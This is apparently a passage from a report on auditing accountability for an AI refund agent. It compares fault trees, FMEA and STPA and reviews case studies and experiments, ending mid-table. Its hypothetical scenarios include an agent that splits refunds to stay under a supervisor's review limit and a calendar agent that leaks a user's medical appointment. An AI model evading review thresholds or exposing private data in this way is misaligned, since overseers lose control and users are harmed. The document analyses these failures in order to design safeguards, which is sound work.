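Fault trees do not record who is responsible for the events in them. An auditor could add this by naming an owner for each basic event, someone who has both the duty and the means to make it less likely. This addition is an illustration and is not part of the published method.

For example, two of the events can be divided further. Suppose the 0.01 probability of a wrong decision consists of 0.008 from existing weaknesses and 0.002 from changes in a new version of the model. Suppose also that the 0.2 probability of a missed alert consists of 0.15 that the monitor fails to flag the payment and 0.05 that it flags the payment but nobody acts on it.

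| Basic event | Probability | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, existing weakness | 0.008 | Product lead, who checks a sample of decisions and can change the instructions |
| Wrong decision, new version | 0.002 | Nobody: vendor and product lead rely on each other |
| Amount below the limit | 0.9 | Nobody has the job of reviewing the limit |
| No flag from the monitor | 0.15 | Nobody: platform engineer keeps the monitor running but does not check what it misses |
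| Flag, but no action | 0.05 | On-call engineer, who should pass flagged payments to the finance controller |

The top event now requires either kind of wrong decision, an amount below the limit, and either kind of missed alert, which gives four minimal cut sets. The case counts below again assume independence and add up to the original 18.

| Minimal cut set | Cases per 10,000 refunds | Events with an owner |
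|---|---|---|
| Existing weakness, below the limit, no flag | 10.8 | Existing weakness |
| Existing weakness, below the limit, no action | 3.6 | Existing weakness; no action |
| New version, below the limit, no flag | 2.7 | None |
| New version, below the limit, no action | 0.9 | No action |

Preventing any one event in a minimal cut set blocks that route to the top event, so a single owner with real control over one of the events may be enough. The third cut set has no owner for any of its events, so nobody has the job of blocking it. An auditor looking for accountability gaps would rank it first, even though it ranks third by frequency. It would become more frequent if the monitor tended to miss the same problems as the agent.

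The retailer can choose where to block this route. The product lead could test new versions before they go live, the finance controller could review the limit, or the platform engineer could test the monitor on real mistakes. Testing new versions is probably the best choice because it would also catch updates that make the agent refuse valid claims.

Assigning an owner to each event does not make anyone accountable for the outcome. The product lead might tolerate some wrong decisions because the monitor exists, while the on-call engineer might neglect flagged payments because the agent is usually right. Someone must also be accountable for the 18 cases as a whole.

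### FMEA: one component at a time

In an FMEA, analysts list each way each component could fail, called a failure mode. They record each failure's effect on the whole system and usually rate how severe the effect is, how often the failure happens and how likely someone is to detect it. Many versions combine the three ratings into a risk priority number, which determines what to fix first.

The pair of amplifiers shows why failure modes matter. Vesely and colleagues suppose that 90% of failures are open circuits, which do no harm because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The remaining 5% are other faults, which they cautiously treat as equally serious. Each amplifier has a 0.001 chance of failing, so its chance of a failure that stops the system is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.0002 for the two. Counting every failure as critical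 would have given 0.002, ten times as much.

For the refund agent, three rows might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Sends the same payment twice | Customer receives double the refund |
| Order database tool | Returns an out-of-date record | Agent refunds an item for a second time |
| Monitor | Does not flag a wrong payment | None, unless the agent has also made a wrong decision |

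The third row shows the main weakness of FMEA, which is that it considers one failure at a time. A silent monitor looks harmless by itself, but it contributes to most of the cases in the fault tree. The split refund might not appear in an FMEA at all, because no component breaks down.

Analysts can extend the table to pairs of failures, but Vesely and colleagues consider this feasible only for fairly simple systems. Six components with three failure modes each give 135 pairs across different components, and the wrong refund happens only when three events occur together.

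A variant called fault hazard analysis is closer to an accountability audit. Engineers developed it for projects involving many organisations and first used it successfully on the Minuteman III missile. It adds a column for the upstream component that could have caused the fault, which helps find faults that cross from one organisation to another. In the monitor's row, this column would list the vendor's model, and the retailer might then ask whether the vendor gives notice of changes. But the column lists only components, so auditors would still have to add the people.

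FMEA is the easiest of the three methods to start because it requires only a design description and a list of parts, but this also makes it easy to do badly. Both fault tree handbooks warn against "mistaking form for substance", where a project becomes an exercise in filling out forms. They also advise against leaving the work to one person, because nobody can foresee every fault in a complicated system.

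### STPA: failures without a broken part

STPA is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought the ferries of Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars on board, and nobody could drive them off even though no part of the cars had failed.

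The method has four steps.

#### Losses and hazards

Analysts first list the losses that matter to anyone with a stake in the system. A loss can be an injury, but it can also be money, privacy or reputation. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A hazard should not mention a component or a cause, because this would narrow the search too early. The retailer might begin with two:

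- H-1: Refund money goes to claims that the policy excludes.
- H-2: Valid claims remain unpaid.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt this step to language-model agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They list the people an agent affects directly or indirectly, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a potential loss. In their example, an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent emails colleagues to move the meeting and tells them why.

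Listing the stakeholders brings the user's privacy and the colleagues' need for prompt notice into the analysis from the start. Doshi and colleagues then derive rules that software outside the agent can enforce, such as keeping private calendar details out of outgoing emails. If the retailer had listed its customers as stakeholders, it would have been harder to overlook the one whose valid claim the agent refused.

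#### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls whom. A controller can be a person, an organisation or software. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, such as an instruction or an approval, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of what is happening below it in the diagram. For a person, this is what they believe is happening there.

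Here is part of the refund agent's control structure as a table:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Set targets for refund costs | Reports from the product lead and finance controller |
| Vendor | Releases new versions of the model | Nothing about the retailer's refund decisions |
| Product lead | Writes the instructions; can order a stop to payments | A sample of decisions |
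| Support supervisor | Approves or rejects large refunds | Only refunds above 200 pounds |
| On-call engineer | None that stops payments | Alerts, day and night |
| Agent | Pays or refuses a claim | Order records and customer messages |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. This structure has two of the flaws they mention. The vendor can change how the agent behaves but gets no feedback on the results, and the on-call engineer gets feedback but can't act on it.

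An arrow in the diagram shows only that a channel exists. The supervisor might not use it, and the people or software below might not obey. The remaining steps examine what could then go wrong.

#### Unsafe control actions

Analysts next take each control action and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Suppose that, after seeing the audit table, the retailer gives the support supervisor a button that suspends the agent. The handbook has a similar example, in which an aircraft's crew can switch off the unit that controls its brakes. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

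| Type | Example for "supervisor suspends the agent" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Supervisor does not suspend the agent while it is paying claims that the policy excludes | H-1 |
| Provided when it causes harm | Supervisor suspends the agent while it is working properly and no staff can take over | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Supervisor suspends the agent hours after the wrong payments begin | H-1 |
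| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Supervisor ends the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault, or leaves it in place for days afterwards | H-1 or H-2 |

The fourth type applies only to actions that have a duration. If the retailer treated "suspend" and "resume" as two separate commands, the same problems would appear as a "resume" that comes too early or too late.

Each entry must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes about it. An entry such as "Supervisor does not suspend the agent because the queue looks normal" would be a mistake at this stage, because it mixes the unsafe action with one of its possible causes.

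Analysts can turn each entry into a requirement by reversing it. From the first entry, the retailer might require the supervisor to suspend the agent within ten minutes whenever the agent is paying excluded claims. The retailer would then have to work out how the supervisor would know that the agent is paying them.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them. Analysts may still miss situations in which an action is unsafe.

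#### Loss scenarios

The final step is to explain why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a correct action might have no effect. In a training presentation, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Vibration from its unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal. The computer's process model then recorded that the craft was on the ground, so the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air.

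The supervisor might fail to suspend the refund agent while it is paying excluded claims. One possible explanation is missing feedback. If the agent splits the refunds, none of the payments appears in the supervisor's queue, so the supervisor believes the agent is working properly and leaves it running. Training the supervisor would not help, because the information never reaches the supervisor.

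Another explanation is that the supervisor lacks the authority to stop the agent. Suppose the finance controller notices the payments and tells the supervisor, who has a button that would stop them. But the written procedure says that only the product lead may order a suspension, and the product lead is on a flight, so the agent keeps paying. In the handbook's basic list of causes, this would count as a flaw in the controller's procedures. If the software rejected the supervisor's command instead, analysts would record the command as an action that was sent but not carried out.

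A person may also fail to act because they are relying on someone else. Leveson and Thomas give the example of maintenance work in which an employee should switch off the power to a component before anyone works on it. The employee might not do so because they believe someone else already has. The supervisor might similarly assume that the on-call engineer has dealt with the agent.

Leveson and Thomas point out that when several operators can each stop a process directly, they can react quickly, but it may become unclear who is responsible, and each may make assumptions about what the others are doing. A single chain of command makes the duties clearer but slower to carry out. The retailer could let both the supervisor and the on-call engineer suspend the agent, provided that each can see whether the other has done so.

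Finally, the supervisor may press the button in time but fail to stop the payments. If the agent has already sent forty payments to the payment tool, they may go out even after the agent is suspended. None of the four original failure scenarios included this possibility.

Finding causes takes imagination, and beginners can get stuck. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to build scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check a list of them for gaps.

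### Managers, vendors and regulators as controllers

STPA can extend well beyond the software because it defines control broadly. Leveson and Thomas count regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture among the ways to control safety. A manager who sets priorities is a controller, and so is a regulator who sets rules and receives reports. Analysts can ask the same four questions about their actions. For example, the vendor could release a new version before the retailer has tested it, which might lead to H-2.

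When the handbook applies STPA to organisations, it adds responsibility, authority and accountability to the description of each controller. Its example is an engineering company in which four units at the same level have to coordinate their projects. The diagram assigns this job to no one, on the assumption that the units will coordinate. Leveson and Thomas note that the job is unlikely to suit the company's president, the only person above all four. A job assigned to no one is the first defect auditors look for when they check accountability, and the diagram shows it even though each unit has its own list of duties.

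For systems that learn from data, the structure should also include the people who build the model. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's failure may originate in its data or training. They recommend including the data's owners, the provider that trains the model, the firm that deploys it and the end users. Of the 31 papers they reviewed, 29 modelled only the system in operation. An analysis with that limit could trace a wrong refund to the model but not to a decision the vendor made months earlier.

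A controller is still not the same as an answerable person. The agent is a controller, since it decides what to pay and receives feedback, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay compensation. Conversely, the finance controller may have to explain a loss to the directors despite having had no control over the payments that caused it.

Feedback also differs from giving an account. The directors might, for example, file a monthly report on refund costs without reading it. For each pair of arrows between two people or organisations, an auditor could use Bovens's definition to ask two further questions. Does the feedback explain decisions, and can the person above impose or at least trigger consequences? If either answer is no, the pair describes supervision at most.

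In the refused customer's case, STPA can reveal that complaints reach only the agent, not the product lead. The obvious remedy is to send the product lead a weekly summary of complaints. This would improve the refund policy, but still nobody would be required to reply to the customer.

### How the methods compare

The following comparison is based on how each method works rather than on evidence from practice. In an experiment with students, however, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that STPA identified more safety requirements than the other two methods but took longer.

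| | RACI matrix | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | List of tasks | One unwanted outcome | List of components | Losses to avoid |
| Unit of analysis | A role's part in a task | Combination of events | Single failure mode | Control action and its feedback |
| Input needed | Tasks, roles and people's own accounts of their duties | A known hazard and a description of the design; probabilities are optional | A description of the system and its components | Losses, and a model of who controls what |
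| Nobody assigned | Yes, if the task is in the list | Only if auditors add owners | Only if auditors add owners | Yes, if no controller can prevent a hazard |
| Mutual reliance | Only if people fill it in separately | Only if auditors question the owners | No, though the fault hazard variant may help | Yes, as a false belief about another controller |
| Wrong party assigned | Partly: it can show an overloaded role | No | No | Yes, if analysts examine goals and knowledge |
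| Nominal owner | No | Only if auditors check what each owner can do | No | Yes, as missing feedback or authority |
| Nobody to complain to | Only if handling complaints is a task | Only if the top event concerns the customer | Only if the complaints channel is a component | Partly: it can show a missing channel, but not whether anyone must reply |

STPA covers the most defects in this comparison, largely because its model includes people from the second step onward. It also takes the most preparation. To complete the control structure, the auditors must know what the supervisor sees on screen and what the vendor learns about refund decisions, and they will probably have to interview both.

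The methods also treat safeguards differently. In a fault tree, a monitor that works most of the time reduces the probability of the top event, and the analysts may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. STPA analysts assume the worst case, so they record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists. This prevents the retailer from dismissing a missing duty by arguing that the monitor will catch the error. However, it also produces long lists that don't show which problems are likely. A fault tree can help the analysts decide which to tackle first.

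The results can go into the audit table. The suspend button alone adds two rows. In the first, payments continue after the supervisor has suspended the agent, and only the platform engineer can stop them, by disabling the payment tool. In the second, valid claims pile up during a long suspension. The supervisor would detect this quickly, but the retailer has not yet decided who would process the claims by hand, so the cell for who repairs the damage is empty.

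## Case studies: what the methods found in real systems

The refund agent's gaps were easy to find because they were built into the example, so real systems are a harder test. Analysts have applied the methods to a flood plan, a fatal car crash, a medical predictor, Google's infrastructure and a calendar agent. How much each case proves depends on whether the analysts already knew about a failure when they started, and on who decided their findings were right.

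### A flood plan with an unassigned duty

Lock and colleagues examined the plan for evacuating Carlisle, in northern England, during a flood. Such plans coordinate emergency services and local authorities that form a single team only for the emergency. They tend to be wordy, and are often inconsistent and incomplete. When the researchers redrew the plan as a responsibility model, the responsibility "Collect Evacuee Information" had no agency attached, because the plan did not assign it to anyone.

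This is the clearest case of a structured reading that found, in advance, a duty assigned to no one. Anyone with the plan can easily verify the finding by checking whether the plan names an agency for the task. However, the plan presumably mentioned the task, or there would have been no box to draw for it.

Lock and colleagues also applied their guidewords to the at-risk register, a list of vulnerable people that the council shares with the emergency services. They gave the highest probability to "incorrect". If the register is wrong, crews may go to evacuate people who are not there and miss others who are. They proposed updating the register more often.

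Investigations of flood plans in Cumbria, the county around Carlisle, found a real example of this problem. Several organisations used evacuation lists that left out people staying in caravan parks, so the parks appeared to be empty. Someone had to be responsible for deciding who belonged on the lists. Updating them more often would probably not have helped, because they did not cover temporary residents.

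The people who developed the method also judged the Carlisle finding, and they do not report whether an agency then took on the duty. It is also unclear whether anyone was already handling the duty in practice. The responders may have had an informal arrangement that was never written into the document, like the bed manager's rounds of the hospital wards.

### The Tempe crash, analysed afterwards

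In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the record of the pedestrian's path each time, so it could not predict a collision in time. The safety driver, who was in the car to take over in an emergency, was not paying attention.

Ryan and colleagues took the findings of the official accident investigation and set out who had which duties, whether each finding contributed to the crash, and what legal consequences followed. They list eight findings. The emergency services' response played no part in causing the crash, and the other seven did:

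| Contributing factor | Whose role | Duty | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver not attentive | Safety driver | Legal duty, and compliance with training | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | None identified | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis of experimental systems | Uber | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
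| Weak safety culture | Uber | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
| Pedestrian crossed illegally | Pedestrian | Legal duty | None |
| Little state or federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | None |

Four of the seven factors belong to Uber. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the civil claim out of court, so no court ruled on its civil liability. Ryan and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity to resolve important legal questions. Only the person nearest to the accident pleaded guilty, as one would expect from Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

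The second row is the most useful for an auditor. The safety driver was there to watch the software, but Ryan and colleagues could not identify any duty on Uber to check that the driver was watching. Uber had underestimated automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a system they have come to trust. An auditor could have asked in advance who would notice if the driver stopped looking at the road.

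Their diagram of the accident also shows how other people's shortcomings affected the driver. Poor risk analysis affected the software's performance, and the software warned too late, which left the driver less time to react. An earlier warning would have partly made up for the driver's complacency.

Some of the labels in the diagram are debatable. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture, but they mark only a causal link for the poor risk analysis. They reason that this failing may not have been voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver and discouraged from raising safety concerns. Arguably, though, the pressure came at least partly from Uber itself. Ryan and colleagues accept that such classifications may be highly subjective and want to develop firmer criteria.

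The diagram leaves out the pedestrian because the pedestrian had no task to perform. This limits its use in an accountability audit, because a model that includes only people with tasks can't show whether a victim, or a victim's family, has anyone to turn to.

Ryan and colleagues also acknowledge that they already knew about the accident. The responsibility model organized causes that investigators had identified. The Tempe case therefore shows that the method can describe a complicated failure clearly, but it is weak evidence that anyone using the method in 2017 would have predicted the failure.

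### A diabetes predictor, analysed in advance

For that reason, Ryan and colleagues added a second case, in which no accident had occurred. They were developing a system that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can disregard it.

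Drawing the model immediately revealed a gap. The model included a box for good practice in developing AI medical devices, but no organisation to attach to it, because there was no established guidance. The developers had no power to close this gap. An audit can reveal a missing duty that belongs to a regulator or a standards body, and the firm then has to decide whether to go ahead without it.

Ryan and colleagues used the guidewords to find another gap. Many different suppliers had written the software tools used to build the predictor, and nobody had the task of checking that these tools were good enough for medical use. A bug in one of them could go undetected during development and distort the predictions clinicians see. The tools are difficult to check because their source code may be unavailable and no one can test the predictor on every possible combination of patient data. Ryan and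 colleagues added the checking task to the model. They also gave the developer the job of assessing the training data, which unknown staff at many clinics had entered over the years.

The published extract of the analysis has seven rows, each with a possible problem and a way to reduce it. Four of the seven remedies rely on the clinician's expertise. The clinician is expected to resolve the problem if the prediction is wrong, if it is right but conflicts with the clinician's view, or if its explanation is unhelpful. Each remedy is sensible by itself, but Ryan and colleagues point out that together they could overload the clinician, lengthen consultations and create the liability sink that the analysis was meant to prevent. The retailer's support supervisor had the same problem when every repair to the audit table gave the supervisor another job.

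The method's authors again judged these findings, and in this case they were also building the system. After an incident, they could check whether the model had covered the cause, but they can't ethically arrange one.

### STPA at Google

Google probably has the largest published body of experience with these methods in ordinary software. Its engineers first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference on keeping online services reliable. The best-known result comes from an early pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to a 2021 Google report by Tim Falzone and John Thomas, quoted by Mylius (2025) in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

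That is an impressive result for little effort, but it is an estimate of what would have happened. The incidents had presumably already occurred, and it is easier to recognise the cause of a known outage in a list of hazards than to identify it beforehand and persuade a team to fix it. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

#### The quota outage

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes one outage in detail. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing capacity, and a program automatically lowers the quota when the service consistently uses less. In 2021 the program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed.

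The designers had foreseen that a quota might be wrong, so the program delayed the reduction for several weeks to give someone time to intervene. But nobody received notice of the pending change, and the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same event, with a delay of 30 days. In that account, there were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

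The delay was a safeguard only if a particular person used it, and the design depended on an unspecified "someone". Falzone and Treynor Sloss suggest a checklist that would catch this, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Anyone or anything that controls a process needs four things:

- a goal
- a way to affect the process
- a model of how the process works
- a way to observe its current state

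Google's engineers presumably had the first three, but they lacked the fourth, so they could not have acted however capable they were. An auditor could ask anyone listed as accountable the same four questions, as a quick test of whether that person is an owner in name only.

The article presents the analysis as if it came before the outage, but it also says that Google missed its chance because nobody was looking for this kind of hazard, so the analysis probably came afterward. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems, and that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios. They do not say how many of these were serious.

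#### Road closures on a map

A smaller case is better evidence because the system had not been built yet. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a design for adding road closures to Google Maps. The software would read a file of current closures, compare it with the previous version and add any new ones. Colleagues had reviewed and approved the design.

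Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time. They started from a loss in which drivers were sent into a street closed for a parade, and asked how a closure could be missing from the map. Suppose a closure first appears in version 2 of the file, but the attempt to add it to the map fails. When version 3 arrives, the software compares it with version 2, finds no difference and does nothing, so the closure never reaches the map. The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map.

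The first session found about three flaws, and the developers asked for more. In the end, five engineers spent about 27 hours in total finding seven flaws and fixing them by rewriting the design document. The developers accepted the findings even though they had to do the extra work, which makes their judgement more convincing than an analyst's own.

The flaw Klein explains, though, is a mistake in the software's logic, not a missing duty. STPA found it without anyone having to ask who was accountable. If the retailer ran a similar session on its refund agent, it might fix several faults in the payment tool and still have nobody who could stop payments at night.

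Of the Google cases, *STPA for Program Management* (2025) is the closest to an accountability audit. It analyses a programme that selected training material on generative AI for Google's product teams. Most of the controllers in its diagram are people: leaders who supply staff and support, a team that selects the material, and representatives from each division. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about 50 hours on the analysis, mostly at an hour a week. They considered the results accurate but not exhaustive.

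#### How easily others could do the same

Google's results depended on people who knew the method well. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop turned up. Attendees enjoyed it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. In an earlier course, seven participants brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. A retailer without an experienced facilitator would probably achieve less than Google did.

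### A calendar agent and its rules

The calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues is the only language-model agent in these cases whose analysis goes all the way from possible losses to specific safeguards. This is the agent that might mention a user's medical appointment to coworkers while moving a meeting. It can list events, change an event and send email.

Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from the losses. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about every change. A language model might comply most of the time, but nobody could guarantee it, so they turned the requirements into rules about tools and data. An email must not contain anything private to someone other than its recipient, and each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

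Separate software would check each tool call before it ran, using four kinds of rule. The right-hand column illustrates how the retailer could use them.

| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data going into an email | Refunding more than the customer paid |
| Require | An email to each attendee after a change | A way to reach a human after each refusal |
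| Allow without asking | The first notice to each attendee | A small refund on an order with no earlier refunds |
| Ask a person | Whether to include private information | Any payment that takes an order's total refunds above 200 pounds |

The last rule in the right-hand column would stop the split refund.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic and searching for ways it can go wrong. Without the rules, the search quickly found a sequence of steps in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no violation within the limits of the search, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. They tested only a mathematical model and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

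The guarantee also depends on someone correctly labeling which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues want tool suppliers to provide these labels, and suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require certification. If a medical appointment is labeled "public", the rule will let it through. The paper does not name anyone who would answer for a wrong label or an outdated rule. An audit table would need a separate row for each new safeguard.

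Mylius also applied STPA to an AI agent and concludes that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, although other systematic methods might find them too.

### How strong the evidence is

The table compares what the main cases found with the defects that an accountability audit looks for.

| Case | Timing | Accountability defect | Who judged the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle flood plan | Before a failure | Nobody assigned to collect information | The method's authors |
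| Tempe crash | After | No duty to check the driver's attention | The method's authors, using official findings |
| Diabetes predictor | Before | Nobody assigned to check the tools; overloaded clinician | The method's authors, who were also the developers |
| Quota outage | Probably after | Nobody watching for the pending change | Google's engineers |
| Road closures | Before | None described | Google's engineers and the system's developers |
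| Calendar agent | Before, in a worked example | None described | The method's authors, using a formal model |

The most common defect in these cases is a duty with no owner. No case clearly shows mutual reliance, perhaps because most analysts worked from documents or with a single team rather than questioning the parties separately.

The cases also lack a count of missed flaws, so we can't judge how good a result it is to find seven in a design. Klein's team had analysed only about a fifth of the control structure when it found its seven, and says that Google rarely completes an analysis because the first part turns up so much. Stopping early is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it leaves any flaws in the other four-fifths unknown.

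Aviation provides a better model for a test. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe how about 20 specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already assessed using standard methods. Safety problems had since emerged in operation, but the organisers didn't tell the specialists about them until they had finished. The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

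This design largely removes hindsight, but a second team might have found some of the same flaws with the old methods, just by taking a fresh look. The eleven key findings are the participants' own conclusions, and none gives the number of later problems that STPA caught or missed. In one finding, most participants believed STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but the causes of those accidents were well known by then. The lead author is again Thomas, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

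A company that already runs agents could repeat the aviation test on a small scale. It would give an audit team the original design of an agent that has since had several incidents, without telling the team what the incidents were. Someone outside the team would then count how many of the incidents appeared in the audit table, and how many of those rows correctly showed that nobody was able to act.

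## Experiments and interviews that compare the methods

A case study can show that a method finds real gaps, but not that another method would have missed them, so researchers have tried different methods on the same system. None of these safety comparisons measured accountability, and the one study that focused on responsibility gaps relied mostly on students.

### The Stuttgart experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had found no earlier experiment comparing fault trees, FMEA and STPA, so they ran one at the University of Stuttgart in 2014. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time:

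| System | Complexity | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Low | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Medium | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | High | Group A | Group C | Group B |

Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method. It then had two hours to write software safety requirements, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. The students compared their individual lists and merged them into one.

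| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of all requirements reported | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean share of requirement types | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Median share of requirement types | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The paper's text describes 0.60 and 0.30 as means, but its own table shows that they are medians.

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant for every pair of methods, though only narrowly for FMEA and fault trees (p = 0.044). STPA was significantly slower than the other two methods. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use.

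The STPA groups reported the most requirements partly because they worked longer. Per hour, they reported about 23% of all the requirements, compared with 21% for the FMEA groups and 16% for the fault tree groups. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found others if they had been given longer.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the true answers that someone finds. Nobody knew the true number of requirements, so they divided each method's count by the total that all three methods reported. Suppose three teams audit the refund agent and write down 18, 13 and 9 different failure scenarios, 40 in total. The first team's recall is 18/40 = 0.45. If all three teams miss a scenario, such as the split refund, no team's recall falls. If they miss 60, the first team has found 18 of 100 scenarios, but its recall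 is still 0.45.

The three mean shares also add up to exactly 1. This would happen if no requirement appeared on more than one list, which seems unlikely for groups studying the same system, or if the total counted a shared requirement once for each list. In the second case, the shares measure only the relative lengths of the lists, not how much STPA found that the other methods missed.

The measure of requirement types may also favour STPA. Its categories came partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. One category is missing feedback, which analysts using STPA are specifically told to look for.

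Each method's averages come from only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. They also worked on software requirements, so the experiment can't show which method is best at finding a duty that nobody holds. At most, it suggests that beginners with a couple of hours will write a longer and more varied list with STPA.

### Later comparisons

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out that people who helped develop STPA ran earlier comparisons that favoured it. In one, on an air traffic procedure, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

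Their own comparison used a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer then applied FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at Sulaman's results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time. The two methods gave similar results.

Both the results and the time taken differ from Stuttgart. Experienced analysts without a deadline may get more out of FMEA than students do. But only one person carried out each analysis, so the study can't separate the method's effect from the analyst's.

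The study uses a better definition of effectiveness. A method has to find many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, so an analyst can't do well just by writing a long list.

It also shows a problem with FMEA's risk priority numbers, which multiply ratings for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. On scales of 1 to 5, a failure to hand the brakes back to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as a measuring device was equally severe but much less likely, and scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead. If the retailer ranked its audit table this way, a rare but disastrous failure that nobody could stop might end up near the bottom.

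Comparisons that count hazards also tend to favor the method with the larger diagram. Qi and colleagues compared STPA with DeepSTPA, their extension of it, which also covers the development process and the inner functions of learned components. DeepSTPA found more hazards but took longer and was more complex. They call the higher count unsurprising because the extension includes more control actions for analysts to examine.

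A more convincing test would check the analysis against what later goes wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. The retailer could run such a test with fairly little effort by keeping its original audit table unchanged and checking each new incident against it.

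### Would two teams find the same gaps?

If two competent teams would produce very different audit tables, the retailer should not put much trust in either. It is hard to find studies that give several independent teams the same system and method and then count the overlap in their results.

The Stuttgart students wrote individual lists before merging them, but the paper reports only the merged results. Sulaman and Beer sorted their hazards into those that both methods found and those that only one found, but each had used a different method. Even the sorting required judgement, since Beer spotted a match that Sulaman had missed. Mao and colleagues cite research showing that experienced engineers differ in how they identify, classify and prioritise requirements, so audit teams are likely to disagree somewhat.

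The retailer could use this disagreement to estimate how many failure scenarios both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 15 scenarios are also half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about five.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many they catch again. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. But both teams will probably find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones, so five is likely to be too low.

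### A method aimed at responsibility gaps

Mao and colleagues offer a method that looks for responsibility gaps directly. It has four steps:

1. Classify the system by how often people can intervene and how well they can see its reasoning.
2. Classify each person's role by their authority and by what they do, such as approving results or monitoring the process.
3. Look up the combination of system and role in a table of likely gaps.
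4. Write requirements that would close each gap.

A separate table supports each of the first three steps. The first has four types of system, and the second has five common roles. The third combines them into 20 possible gaps. The refund agent belongs to the type called "autonomous generation", because people rarely intervene in small refunds and cannot easily see why the agent grants them. For this type, the table predicts gaps like these:

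| Role | Who has it at the retailer | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
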